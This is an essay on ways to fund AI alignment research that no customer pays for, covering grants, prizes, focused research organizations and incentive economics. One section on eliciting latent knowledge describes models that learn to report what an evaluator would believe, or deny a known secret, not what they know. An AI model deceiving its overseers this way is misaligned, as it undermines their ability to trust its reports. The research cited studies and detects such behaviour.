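# Prizes, focused research organizations and other ways to fund AI research that no customer pays for

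## Research without a customer, and the ways to pay for it

Most research on artificial intelligence (AI) eventually has a customer. A company pays people to make a model more capable, then gets its money back by selling access to the model. Some research can't make its money back because it benefits the public at large, and nobody can send the public a bill. Research into what AI systems should value and whom they should serve is probably the clearest example. Governments, foundations and private donors pay for some of it. They can use grants, prizes, purchase commitments, temporary research organizations, matching funds or payment after the fact. These methods differ in when the funder pays, what the researcher has to show in return and who bears the loss if the work fails. Choosing among them is fairly easy when the funder can describe success in advance. Funders usually can't do that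 for questions about values, and experts may still disagree after the research produces an answer.

### Why nobody buys it

The economist Arrow (1962) gave the standard explanation for why private firms would spend too little on research. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* describes research as the production of information, which is hard to sell. Copying it costs almost nothing, so the first buyer can pass it on to everyone else. Buyers can't judge what it is worth before they see it, and once they have seen it they don't need to pay. Arrow gives the example of a metal that turns out, after elaborate tests, to resist high heat. Everyone who then relies on that property is using the finding, and so is the next inventor who tests related metals, but no workable patent law could make all of them pay. A firm also risks paying for tests that find nothing. Arrow expected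 the shortfall to be worst in basic research, whose only use is as an input to more research. Governments or other bodies that don't base their spending on profit and loss would have to provide the missing money.

AI companies do have some reason to pay for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing firms. The supplier's safety training helps every firm, while a firm's own extra training helps only that firm. Competition generally pushes the firms to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profits. The supplier may spend too little, because it bargains with each firm over fees and captures only part of what its safety work is worth to them. But the model leaves out catastrophic risks, and it counts harm only when that harm hurts a firm, such as through a damaged reputation or a regulator's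 penalty, so it ignores injuries that nobody traces back to the firm.

Such injuries may be a large part of the problem. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, and private incentives to prevent harm weaken when it is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A company may even have a reason to avoid some research, and *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) points to work whose findings could hurt a product's sales or its treatment by regulators. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes an argument like Arrow's, that exploratory safety research looks undersupplied because its costs come up front and its results spill over to everyone. Published safety research is close to what economists call a "public good", something that anyone can use without paying and without leaving less for others.

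AI research most clearly lacks a customer when it concerns people who are affected by a system but don't operate it. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, where an AI system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, where it also takes account of everyone else it affects. In one of their examples, a developer builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, learns that it is driving political polarization, and carries on because the system does what its operator wants. Developers have strong commercial reasons to solve direct alignment, but Korinek and Balwit think that social alignment "may be an afterthought".

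Suppose a company worked out a good rule for when an assistant should refuse a user's request because it would harm a stranger. The stranger isn't a customer, and the user might well prefer a product without the rule. Publishing the rule would give it to every competitor, and keeping it secret would leave outsiders unable to judge whether it treats them fairly. Companies write such rules anyway, but they are interested parties. Forethought, a research organization that favours giving AI systems some concern for society beyond their users, raises the worry in *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* that the drives a company builds in might reflect its values and neglect other people's. That seems a good reason for someone other than the companies to fund some of the research.

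### Push, pull and the mechanisms

With push funding, the funder pays before the work happens, whatever the result, and so bears the loss if the work fails. With pull funding, the funder promises money in advance but pays only for results, so the researcher bears that loss. Arrow observed that any way of reducing people's risk can also weaken their incentive to succeed, and that payment by results would leave inventors with risks they could only partly hedge.

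Grants are the most familiar kind of push funding. With a project grant, the funder judges a proposal and the people behind it, then pays for the proposed work, usually up front or as costs arise. *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms* (Clancy, Esche and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a US National Science Foundation grant that paid for the Stanford research behind Google's PageRank. A researcher grant, such as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's renewable seven-year awards, goes to a person or group who then choose what to work on. The funder bears the risk of failure in both cases, and with a researcher grant also the risk that the researcher's interests drift away from the funder's.

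A focused research organization (FRO) is a non-profit team, run much like a start-up, that a funder supports for a limited time to build one defined tool, dataset or system as a public good. The team gets salaries and equipment from the start. If the plan is wrong, the funder bears the loss, which can be large because the whole organization depends on that one plan.

An inducement prize is a reward that a funder announces in advance to draw people into working on a problem, unlike an honour for past work. An absolute prize goes to whoever meets a fixed target. The Ansari XPRIZE, for instance, offered $10 million for the first private reusable spacecraft to reach 100 km twice within two weeks. If nobody meets the target, the funder keeps the money and the entrants lose what they spent. A relative prize goes to the best entry, as ranked by a measure or by judges. Somebody normally wins, so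 the funder risks paying for a poor entry, and every entrant still risks working for nothing.

An advance market commitment (AMC) is a binding promise to top up the price of a set quantity of a future product if it meets a given specification. The producer pays for development and receives the top-up only as the product sells, so it bears the risk of technical failure and often some of the risk of weak demand. An AMC needs a product that people buy by the unit, such as a vaccine, so it is a poor fit for research whose result is an argument.

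Under quadratic funding, many people give to projects they like, and a funder divides a matching pool by a formula that favours projects with many donors over those with a few large donors. A project usually gets its money once the round closes, without having to deliver a result first, so the donors and the funder bear the risk that it fails.

Retroactive funding pays for finished work that judges consider valuable. It resembles a prize, except that the funder doesn't have to specify the goal in advance. Researchers therefore risk both that the work fails and that the judges don't value it, and they need income in the meantime. An impact certificate, a tradable claim on any later reward, is meant to help with this. The researcher sells it to an investor to raise money now, and the investor takes over the risk. Investors presumably pay less when the judges are hard to predict.

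### What the funder may not know

Which of these mechanisms makes sense depends heavily on what the funder doesn't know. Clancy and colleagues begin their framework for choosing a mechanism by asking about three separate things the funder may not know.

The funder may lack a clear problem. "Make AI good for society" gives a researcher little idea of what to work on. Or the problem may be clear enough, but the funder lacks a test for a solution. Clancy and colleagues give the example of AI safety, where a policymaker can know that AI systems pose risks without being able to specify what a verifiably safe one would look like. To pay for results, the funder needs a verifiable target, meaning a success condition that an outsider could check and a contract could be based on. "Improve pandemic preparedness" is too vague to check, but an outsider could check whether a vaccine is at least 75% effective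 against two genera of coronavirus.

The funder may also not know who can do the work. Track records help in an established field but much less in a new one. This gap is independent of the others, since a funder can have an excellent test without knowing who can pass it.

### Examples, from easy to hard to check

A machine-checked proof is among the best verifiable targets. The researcher writes the proof in a formal language, and a computer program checks every step. Anyone can repeat the check, usually with much less effort than it took to find the proof. Somebody still has to read the formal statement of the theorem to make sure it is what the funder wanted proved, because a correct proof of the wrong statement is useless to the funder.

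A benchmark score is almost as easy to check, but more of the work comes at the beginning. The organizers of the ARC Prize, a contest in which AI systems attempt reasoning puzzles, keep some test tasks private so that entrants can't train on the answers. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the organizers also had members of the public try the puzzles, and kept a task in the second version of the benchmark only if at least two people had solved it. Scoring an entry then mostly means running it and counting the correct answers, though the count can't show whether a high score means what the funder hopes.

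Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report honestly what it knows, is a harder case. The Alignment Research Center, which has no connection to the ARC Prize, ran a contest on it in 2022. In the standard example, a camera points at a diamond on a pedestal. A thief takes the diamond and hacks the camera so that the picture doesn't change. A model that predicts what the camera will show may have worked out that the diamond is gone, but its trainers see only the picture and reward the answers that look right to them. The model may therefore learn to report what a person watching the picture would believe instead of what it has worked out. Both ways of answering give the same result in every situation that the trainers can check correctly.

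Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that feedback on behaviour alone can't rule out an agent that imitates its evaluator's verdicts instead of answering honestly. Suppose the evaluator marks every answer correctly during training but would make mistakes elsewhere. A training method that doesn't favour any of the agents that perform equally well in training may then produce either an honest agent or an imitator. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and their pattern is learnable, every fully capable agent will be an imitator. A funder therefore can't treat a run of good answers as proof that a method works.

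One way for a funder to check a proposal is to have experts try to break it. Under the rules in the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entrant could win by specifying a training strategy that survived every counterexample on a published list, so that the judges would need a new one to defeat it. One counterexample is enough to reject a proposal, but if the judges find none, they may only have run out of ideas. Judging is also slow, and few people are qualified to do it. The center received 197 proposals, and in *ELK prize results* it admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls" and to slightly inconsistent standards between the two halves of the contest.

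The other option is to test methods where the researchers already know the answer. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret while denying they knew it, then scored techniques by how well they helped an auditor guess it. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) gives a model a question with several candidate answers and reads from its internal states which one it recognizes as correct. Across eight models, the method reached a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, where guessing would give 0.25. A funder could write a contract around numbers like these if it paid to build and run the tests. But it would be paying for success on questions people can already answer, and ELK matters most for questions they can't.

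The hardest case is the question of whose wishes an AI assistant should follow when its user's instructions harm people outside the conversation. Such instructions can be everyday requests. *TrustMI* (2026) includes a complaint to the landlord about a neighbour and a refund claim that rests on events the assistant can't verify. The assistant will never hear the neighbour's side of the story, which may be different.

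*Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces guidance for Claude, Anthropic's assistant, that compares it to a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes. *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025) suggests, as a starting point, that an AI agent should do nothing that would be illegal for its user. These are only partial answers, and neither helps much with the neighbour, since an unfair complaint can be legal. Refusing whenever an outsider might suffer is not a solution either, because *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) counts serving society at the user's expense as a failure of alignment, along with serving the user at society's expense.

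A funder can check some of this. Korinek and Balwit argue that a society can agree on many important choices even when it can't rank all of them, so an answer fails if it contradicts settled agreement, for instance about saving lives. A lawyer can say whether a proposed rule is lawful, engineers can measure whether a model follows it, and a survey can show how many people accept it. These checks take anything from a few hours of a lawyer's time to a full research project.

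How an AI should act where people reasonably disagree about morals is a question about what ought to happen, and it has no agreed test for a right answer. *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) examines crowdsourcing, training on human ratings and training on written principles, and finds that none gives enough justification or political legitimacy in such cases. The entries therefore need human judges, perhaps philosophers, lawyers and some of the people the answer would affect. They need hours for each serious entry, and a different panel might choose a different winner. Without an answer key, nobody can measure how much of a verdict is judging noise, the part that depends on who judged and not on the work.

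## What economic theory says about choosing a mechanism

A funder that knew what every project would cost and what its result would be worth could pick the projects with the largest net benefit and pay for them on delivery. Gallini and Scotchmer (2002), in *Intellectual Property*, use this case as their benchmark, so a funder needs a more elaborate mechanism only because researchers know things that it doesn't. They credit Wright (1983), in *The Economics of Invention Incentives*, with the first formal analysis of how to choose between patents, prizes and research contracts given this gap in knowledge. Patents let firms act on what they privately know about an invention's value, but users then pay monopoly prices. Prizes avoid monopoly prices if the funder can tell what the result is worth. With a contract, the funder can also choose who does the work.

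Patents are little help to someone with a good argument about whose wishes an AI assistant should follow, which leaves prizes and contracts. These differ partly in who decides how many people try. *Procuring Knowledge* (Maurer and Scotchmer, 2003) describes a model by Wright in which all the researchers have the same idea and only the sponsor is uninformed. Each attempt may fail, independently of the others, so each additional attempt raises the chance of success, but by less than the one before.

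Suppose each attempt costs $100,000 and fails 80% of the time, and a success is worth $1 million. The first attempt adds $200,000 of expected benefit, the fourth about $102,000 and the fifth only $82,000, so the funder should want four attempts. But if the funder offers the full $1 million as a prize, and all entrants have an equal chance of winning, researchers have reason to enter until there are eight entrants. The last four attempts together cost $400,000 and add about $242,000 of expected benefit. A funder who hires researchers directly can stop at four, and a prize of $700,000 would also attract exactly four. Both solutions assume the funder knows the odds of success, which seems optimistic for most research.

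Maurer and Scotchmer criticize models like Wright's more broadly for leaving out the possibility that ideas are scarce. If only one person has thought of a promising approach, the funder's main problem is finding that person, and duplicated effort matters much less.

### Matching the mechanism to what the funder knows

Clancy and colleagues turn this line of thought into a practical guide. They sort 15 mechanisms by the funder's answers to their three questions. A mechanism is "viable" in their sense if the funder can write an enforceable contract for it and knows enough to set the terms and choose the parties. For each combination of answers, they also mark the mechanisms that make the fullest use of what the funder knows:

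| Can state the problem | Can specify a solution | Can identify able people | Mechanisms marked as making the fullest use of this |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Not applicable | No | Field building, R&D tax credits |
| No | Not applicable | Yes | Researcher grants, in-house research |
| Yes | No | No | Relative prizes |
| Yes | No | Yes | Coordinated research programmes, joint ventures, R&D contracts |
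| Yes | Yes | No | Absolute prizes, milestone payments, AMCs, per-unit subsidies |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Procurement contracts, project grants, loans |

Field building means training people and creating shared resources for a whole discipline. In a coordinated research programme, directors actively manage a portfolio of projects, as they do at the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. An R&D contract sets a timeline, a budget and deliverables. Milestone payments reward steps towards a target.

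Mechanisms that need little information mostly stay viable as the funder learns more. Field building and tax credits are viable in every row, and researcher grants are viable whenever the funder can identify able people. The marked mechanisms have only a presumption in their favour, based on the reasoning that a funder who knows more can write more precise terms, which give researchers stronger incentives and more direction.

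Absolute prizes, milestone payments, advance market commitments and per-unit subsidies pay when somebody meets a condition fixed in advance, so they are viable only where the funder can specify a solution. The funder doesn't need to do this for a relative prize, because it only has to rank the entries.

In the table, relative prizes are viable when the funder can state the problem but can't identify able people, stop being viable when it can identify them, and become viable again when it can also specify a solution. This is odd, because knowing who is able shouldn't make a contest unenforceable, though it may make one inefficient, since the funder could avoid duplicated work by hiring the best people directly.

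### Running the examples through the table

Choosing a mechanism is easy for a machine-checked proof because the funder can specify exactly what counts as a solution. It can offer an absolute prize if it doesn't know who will find the proof, or pay a team it trusts through a contract or project grant. Much the same is true of a benchmark score.

A funder can state the problem of ELK, or of AI safety in general, without being able to specify a solution. According to the table, a relative prize suits a funder that doesn't know who could make progress, while a coordinated programme, a joint venture or an R&D contract suits one that does. The Alignment Research Center's contest fell somewhere between an absolute and a relative prize, because it published a standard for entrants but needed judges to decide who had met it. Clancy and colleagues accept that their yes-or-no answers are matters of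 degree.

In the normative example, the choice of mechanism depends on how the funder words the question. "Work out what AI should value" is probably too vague to count as a stated problem, but asking whose wishes an assistant should follow when its user's instructions harm outsiders seems specific enough. For that narrower question, a funder who can identify able researchers can use researcher grants or coordinated programmes. A funder who can't is left with relative prizes and field building, because tax credits, though viable, can't steer anyone towards the question.

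So the framework puts ELK and the normative question in the same category, which seems wrong. A counterexample can refute an ELK proposal whatever the judges' tastes, but two competent judges may fully understand the same two entries on the normative question and still rank them in opposite orders. The framework has no separate category for problems where the funder won't be able to recognize a solution after seeing it.

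This also makes it harder to identify able people. Clancy and colleagues say that selecting people in advance is worthwhile if track records, proposals or peer review are meaningfully correlated with ability, or if the candidates are about equally good. In engineering, a funder can check whether people with good track records go on to build things that work. In ethics, it can check whether they publish and whether other philosophers respect them, but it is much harder to check whether they are more likely to be right about AI. A funder that feels sure it knows the right people may therefore be mistaking agreement with its own views for ability.

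Two other considerations can change the choice within a row, and both favour grants and coordinated programmes over prizes. First, a prize is paid only after the work is done, so researchers have to finance themselves until then. Clancy and colleagues warn that this can exclude the people most likely to succeed. A philosopher on a one-year contract, for example, can't easily spend that year on a chance of winning. Second, competition gives researchers a reason to keep partial results to themselves, which is probably a serious problem where much of the progress comes from criticizing each other's drafts.

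### Where the framework is weak

Clancy and colleagues don't include FROs among their 15 mechanisms. An FRO has features of both a coordinated programme and an R&D contract. The funder doesn't need a verifiable target, because no payment depends on one, but it needs a plan definite enough to hire people for. FROs therefore probably suit a funder that can state the problem and identify a team.

Quadratic funding is also missing, and it is harder to place because the three questions are about what the funder knows, or can find out through auctions, requests for proposals and expert panels. Under quadratic funding, a crowd of donors supplies some of the information the funder lacks by showing which projects they care about. It could therefore be useful to a funder who can't state the problem, as long as the donors have some idea of what is worth funding.

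The treatment of project grants looks like a mistake, or at least too strict. In the table, they are viable only if the funder can answer yes to all three questions, but according to the accompanying text, being able to state a problem precisely is enough to make them possible. The stricter rule may come from the idea that the funder of a project grant has to assess the problem, the performer and the proposed solution. But assessing a proposal is much easier than specifying a verifiable solution. A panel can decide that a two-year study of moral disagreement is well planned without having a view on how the disagreement should end. A funder who took the table literally would rule out the grants that fund most normative research.

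The framework also takes the funder's goal as given. Clancy and colleagues say it can inform how to pursue a goal, but can't show which goals deserve public money. Separating those questions is sensible for a vaccine, but in research on whom AI should serve, the goal is part of the dispute, and a funder has to choose grantees or judges who already have opinions about it. Clancy and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether funders who match mechanisms to information in this way get better results.

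### Vague criteria and the hold-up problem

The main argument against paying for results under vague criteria is what economists call the hold-up problem. Suppose a funder promises $1 million for "a convincing account of whose wishes an AI assistant should follow". A team spends two years on it and publishes. The funder now has the account and can save $1 million by saying that it isn't convinced. A court would have no good way to decide who was right. Clancy and colleagues explain that researchers will expect this and put in less effort than the promised reward would justify.

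This happens even with an honest funder if researchers can't tell whether it is honest. Gallini and Scotchmer raised the same worry about proposed vaccine prizes, noting that reasons to withhold a prize are easy to invent. The worry is greater for moral arguments, which are far harder to test than vaccines.

Inventors can sometimes patent their work instead of accepting a prize. Maurer and Scotchmer give the example of John Hyatt, who invented celluloid to win a billiard-ball maker's prize for an ivory substitute, but patented it instead when he realized it had wider uses. An inventor with this option will accept a prize only if it is worth at least as much as the patent. The team with the moral argument has no such alternative, especially once it has published.

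A simple fix is for the funder to commit to paying somebody. It announces its aims and a fixed prize, which goes to the best entry however good or bad it is. A court then only has to check that the funder paid. The funder can't save money by rejecting everyone, so Maurer and Scotchmer conclude that it has no reason to choose anyone but the entrant who came closest to its aims. *Digging for Golden Carrots* (Taylor 1995) analyses such contests as a solution for research whose outcome no court can verify. This is the main theoretical reason to think that relative prizes can work even when the funder hasn't specified a solution.

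The economic argument for prizes assumes that the funder wants the best entry. A foundation with firm views on AI ethics may prefer a weaker entry that agrees with it, and entrants who suspect this will write what the foundation wants to hear. Outside judges would reduce that problem, but they would disagree among themselves.

Maurer and Scotchmer also describe a more elaborate contest, based on work by Che and Gale, in which entrants name their prices before they start. The funder later buys whichever result offers the best value at its agreed price. A court has to enforce only the price. In the simplest version, each of two identical firms stays out with a probability equal to its cost divided by the value of the innovation. If the result is worth four times what it costs, each firm stays out a quarter of the time. The funder then gets nothing in 1 case out of 16. In 9 out of 16, both firms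 produce a result when one would have been enough, but this duplication is needed to keep them competing.

Both contests remove the need to prove quality to a court. They still depend on the funder being able to judge quality, and the funder may not be able to do that when the question is normative.

Grants reverse the hold-up problem. The researcher has the money first, so the funder can't cheat, but the researcher can take the grant and go to the beach. Maurer and Scotchmer explain why this needn't happen even when the funder can't reclaim the money. A researcher who fails to deliver gets no more grants, and a researcher who expects to have many good ideas has a lot to lose. If λ is the number of ideas a researcher has per year, r is the interest rate, c is the cost of carrying out an idea and G is the grant, the researcher will do the work if

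c ≤ (λ/r)(G − c).

A researcher who takes a grant and does nothing saves the cost of the research but loses the value of future grants. At an interest rate of 5%, a researcher with an idea every two years will deliver if the grant is at least 10% above cost. A researcher with one idea in 20 years would need a grant of twice the cost. A funder who pays modestly above cost will therefore keep the researchers who have ideas often and lose the others, without having to measure how often each one has ideas.

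This is a fairly encouraging result for research with no verifiable target, but it depends on the funder noticing when a researcher fails to deliver. A funder of normative work can easily see that no paper appeared. It will find it much harder to see that a researcher put little effort into a paper, so the threat of losing future grants does little to prevent careless work.

Funders can also combine prizes and contracts. *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation* (Che, Iossa and Rey, 2017) studies a buyer who wants someone to come up with an idea and then someone to carry it out cheaply. If the buyer can't verify research effort, and only the firms know what carrying out the idea would cost them, the best arrangement uses both a cash prize and a contract for the follow-up work. A funder could give a prize for a proposed rule about harm to outsiders and then contract with a team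 to test it on real models.

### Paying for the measurable part

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why rewarding whatever a funder can measure can be worse than offering no reward for performance at all. A funder might do this to avoid vague criteria. For the normative question, it could pay according to how reliably a model follows the proposed rule, or how many people accept the rule in a survey.

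One of their examples is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics worried that teachers would work harder on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. When a job has several parts, incentive pay affects how people divide their attention as well as how hard they work. When time is limited, a strong reward for one part in effect penalizes time spent on the others.

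Holmstrom and Milgrom prove an extreme version with the example of a contractor who renovates a house. The client can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the care and attention to detail without which the job is worthless. The contractor doesn't mind working up to some number of hours and has no preference about how to divide them between speed and care. With a fixed fee, the contractor will therefore work those hours and divide them as the client asks. With even a small bonus for speed, the contractor earns the most by spending every hour on speed, and the client gets a worthless job. The best contract in this model therefore has no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind financial risk.

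The moral reasoning behind a proposed rule seems a lot like the contractor's care. Nobody can score the reasoning reliably, and without it a rule isn't worth much, even if a model follows the rule perfectly. If the funder pays for survey approval, researchers will look for rules that sound agreeable, and they may avoid unpopular conclusions they have good reasons to believe.

The extreme result depends on assuming that the contractor's hours are perfectly interchangeable between the two parts of the job, and that the contractor will do some work without a bonus. The second assumption is plausible for academics, many of whom would work on these questions anyway, but the first is more doubtful. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if work on the measured part makes the unmeasured part easier, the case for rewarding the measured part gets stronger. Testing a rule on a model could have this effect,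 because it may turn up awkward cases that improve the moral argument.

They also suggest keeping some strong incentives by splitting the job. The employer gives the easily measured tasks to one person and the hard-to-measure tasks to another, and offers strong rewards only to the first. A funder could pay philosophers by grant to work out a rule, and run a separate prize for engineers who can get models to follow a given rule reliably. The philosophers would then gain nothing by choosing a rule because it is easy to implement.

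### How judging noise weakens a prize

A relative prize can avoid the hold-up problem, but its judges may choose the wrong winner. The effect of such mistakes on entrants is easy to work out in a simple model of a rank-order tournament, the kind of contest Lazear and Rosen (1981) analysed for workers whose pay depends on how they rank against each other.

Two equally able entrants compete for a prize worth V. Each chooses high or low effort. High effort costs c more and always produces a better entry. If the entries differ in quality, the judge picks the better one with probability p. If they are equally good, each wins half the time.

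Suppose both entrants choose high effort. Each has an expected prize of V/2. An entrant who switches to low effort saves c but now wins only when the judge makes a mistake, with probability 1 − p. High effort is worthwhile only if

V/2 − c ≥ (1 − p)V, which means V ≥ c/(p − 1/2).

The condition is the same if the other entrant makes a low effort, so neither entrant has to guess what the rival will do. The prize has to be at least 2.5c if the judge is right 90% of the time, and at least 20c if the judge is right 55% of the time. If the judge is guessing, no prize is large enough.

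With more than two entrants, we need another assumption about how the judge makes mistakes. A simple one is that the judge sometimes sees quality perfectly and otherwise picks an entry at random. The judge then sees quality with probability 2p − 1, where p is still the probability of picking the better of two entries. With n entrants, high effort raises a person's chance of winning by (2p − 1)/n, so the prize must be at least nc/(2p − 1).

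| Chance of picking the better of two entries | Smallest prize, 2 entrants | Smallest prize, 10 entrants |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2c | 10c |
| 90% | 2.5c | 12.5c |
| 75% | 4c | 20c |
| 60% | 10c | 50c |
| 55% | 20c | 100c |

Suppose high effort means an extra $10,000 of work for each of two entrants, and the judge picks the better entry 55% of the time. The funder must then offer a $200,000 prize to get $20,000 of extra work. A funder who trusted the two researchers could buy the same work with two $10,000 grants. If the prize is only $50,000, both entrants will make a low effort and one of them will still collect the money.

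The model leaves out several things that affect how large the prize must be. Entrants may care about doing good work or about their reputations, which reduces the prize required. The prize also has to make entering worthwhile, so with a very accurate judge the basic effort of writing an entry may matter more than the noise. Entrants who dislike risk would want a larger prize.

Better judging can be much cheaper than a bigger prize. If nine judges are each right 55% of the time, make their mistakes independently and decide by majority vote, the panel is right about 62% of the time. The smallest prize for two entrants then drops from 20c to about 8c. In the $10,000 example this saves nearly $120,000, which would pay for a lot of judging. But adding judges won't remove a bias they share. And if they disagree about values, there may be no "better entry" for the majority to find. To an entrant,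 p is then the chance that the panel rewards the kind of effort the funder hoped for, and the funder can raise p only by telling everyone what kind of effort that is.

The general theory mostly supports the claim that noise discourages effort, but "more noise" needs a careful definition. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) cites a result by Drugov and Ryvkin that covers contests with any number of entrants and any set of prizes. One distribution of luck produces at least as much effort as another in all of these contests only if it is at least as concentrated at every percentile. If it is more concentrated at some percentiles and more spread out at others, which distribution produces more effort depends on the contest.

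The effect of extra entrants is less settled than the last column of the table suggests. Taylor found that each researcher's effort falls as more people enter, and concluded that a sponsor shouldn't let everyone in. *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments* (Ryvkin and Drugov, 2020) shows that the effect depends on how luck is distributed. Extra effort changes the result only when an entrant is about level with the best rival. If luck is spread evenly over a fixed range, adding entrants doesn't change how hard each one works. If luck has heavy tails, meaning that extreme flukes are fairly common, the winner of a big contest is often so far ahead that more effort from anyone else wouldn't have changed the result. Total effort can then fall as more people enter. Ryvkin and Drugov note that the value of inventions tends to have heavy tails, because breakthroughs are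 rare and most attempts fail.

Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti's field study, *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, covers 2,775 contestants in 755 software contests to develop algorithms, where the organizers assigned people at random. Most contestants did worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled did better. A funder who cares only about the winning entry might therefore still want a large contest if the best people are likely to enter.

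Limiting entry has a further drawback for normative questions. The funder would have to decide in advance whose arguments are worth reading, and it probably chose a contest because it didn't know. A short first round would keep entry open and let the funder pay a few finalists to do the expensive work. But the judges would still have to pick the finalists from shorter entries, which are probably harder to judge well.

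## Experiments on incentives and on expert judgement

Researchers have tested two parts of this theory by comparing what people do under different kinds of pay and by asking separate groups of experts to judge the same work. None of them studied normative research on AI. Their evidence comes mostly from biomedicine, software contests, machine-learning papers and a game about selling lemonade, so applying it to questions about what AI should value takes some guesswork.

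### How pay affects exploration

The best evidence from working scientists compares two ways of funding biomedical research in the United States. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, mostly gives project grants of three to five years, and its reviewers expect results before they renew a grant. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds researchers rather than specific projects. In the 1990s it appointed investigators for five years, usually renewed them at least once, and gave those it dropped two more years of funding to wind down.

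In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared Howard Hughes investigators with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. The scientists weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, so Azoulay and his colleagues gave more weight to the prizewinners whose earlier careers most resembled the investigators'. They then looked at how each group's output changed after the date of appointment.

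Appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by about 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by about 96%. The investigators also published 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than any they had written before. Azoulay and colleagues took this as a sign that the investigators were making riskier bets. The evidence for that is weakened by the 39% rise in total output, which means the share of papers that flopped hardly changed. Still, that share should have fallen if appointment had brought only more money and a famous name.

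The comparison has two serious limits. The institute picks people it expects to do well, partly on evidence that outsiders never see, so the matched scientists may have been less promising from the start. Its investigators also got more money, prestige, freedom and time all at once, so the data can't separate the effect of tolerating failure from the effect of the money.

A laboratory experiment can change how people are paid while holding everything else constant. Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, had people run a computerized lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location and the lemonade's price, colour, and sugar and lemon content. In a letter, the previous manager described a recipe that worked fairly well in the business district and admitted never having tried another location. The best strategy was to sell cheap, sweet, pink lemonade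 at the school, but players who moved there had to change several of their other choices before the move raised their profits.

One group got a fixed wage, another got half of all its profits, and a third got half of its profits from the last ten rounds only. By the end, more than 80% of the group paid only for later profits were selling at the school, compared with 60% of the fixed-wage group and 40% of the group paid a share of profits from the start. Many in that last group spent the game fine-tuning the old manager's recipe. People on the fixed wage explored more than they did, but less systematically, and only 55% kept careful records of what they had tried, compared with 82% of the group paid for later profits.

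Ederer and Manso then gave two more groups the same terms as the most successful group, except that the game would stop halfway if their early profits were too low. Only 45% of players found the best location when they faced this threat alone, compared with 65% when they knew they would get about $2.50 if the game stopped early. A short grant that a funder renews only after early results is much like the version without the payment.

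The winning scheme paid for measured success in the second half, so it doesn't apply to research without a verifiable target. The comparison between the fixed wage and the profit share is more useful here. The fixed wage did better, which is mildly encouraging for grants, but each group had only about 50 people, and a gap that large would occur roughly 9% of the time if the two schemes were equally good. Huang, Jiang and Li (2025) registered a replication with at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States, and still listed it as ongoing in March 2026.

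Companies seem to have the same problem when they reward researchers for output. Wu and Luo (2025), in *Does pay-for-performance distort researchers' innovation behavior?*, used a policy change to study performance pay at listed Chinese firms. The firms produced fewer inventions and more "utility models", a lesser kind of patent. Their researchers earned more by producing more results of lower quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument about measurable tasks would predict this.

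### What extra rivals do

Theorists disagree about whether a funder offering a prize should let everyone enter. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, found that the answer depends on the problem. They used records from TopCoder, a company whose members compete to write software. In its regular contests, entrants had 75 minutes to solve three problems, and a program tested and scored their code. TopCoder split the entrants into online "rooms" of up to 20 people who competed mainly with each other. Because some people signed up but didn't appear, the number of competitors in most rooms varied between about 15 and 20, more or less by accident. The data cover 645 problems and 9,661 combinations of a room and a problem.

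The average score was about 283, and each extra competitor in a room lowered the room's average by nearly 5 points. The top score hardly changed. Boudreau and colleagues attribute the steady top score to two effects that roughly cancel. More rivals weaken effort, as Taylor's theory predicts, but each one also adds another chance of an unusually good solution.

They then separated problems of one standard type, such as simple mathematics, from problems that combined several types and had no standard approach. Each extra rival cut the top score by about 5.5 points on the standard problems but raised it by about 2.2 points on the mixed ones. That difference is statistically significant. Judging by the published margins of error, the gain on the mixed problems is probably too small by itself to distinguish from zero, so the safer reading is that extra rivals do little harm when nobody knows the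 right approach.

Some highly skilled entrants may try harder as a contest grows, because with more rivals they expect the best rival entry to be better. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* reaches this result by correcting an earlier theoretical model in which every entrant put in less effort as the contest grew. The result fits the randomized software contests in which the most skilled people did better against more rivals.

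The benefit of open entry depends on how reliably the best entry can be identified. TopCoder could run every program and see which was best. Questions about whose wishes an AI should follow seem to suit open entry because they surely have no standard approach, but people would have to judge the answers. If the quality of entries follows a bell curve, going from 10 entries to 20 raises the expected quality of the best one by about a third of a standard deviation. If judges' scores have a correlation of only 0.5 with true quality, the expected quality of the entry they pick rises by half as much, and they have twice as much to read.

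### How far reviewers agree

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) copied the NIH's review process as closely as they could. They had 43 experienced reviewers assess the same 25 applications. An application's outcome appeared to depend more on which reviewer got it than on the research it proposed.

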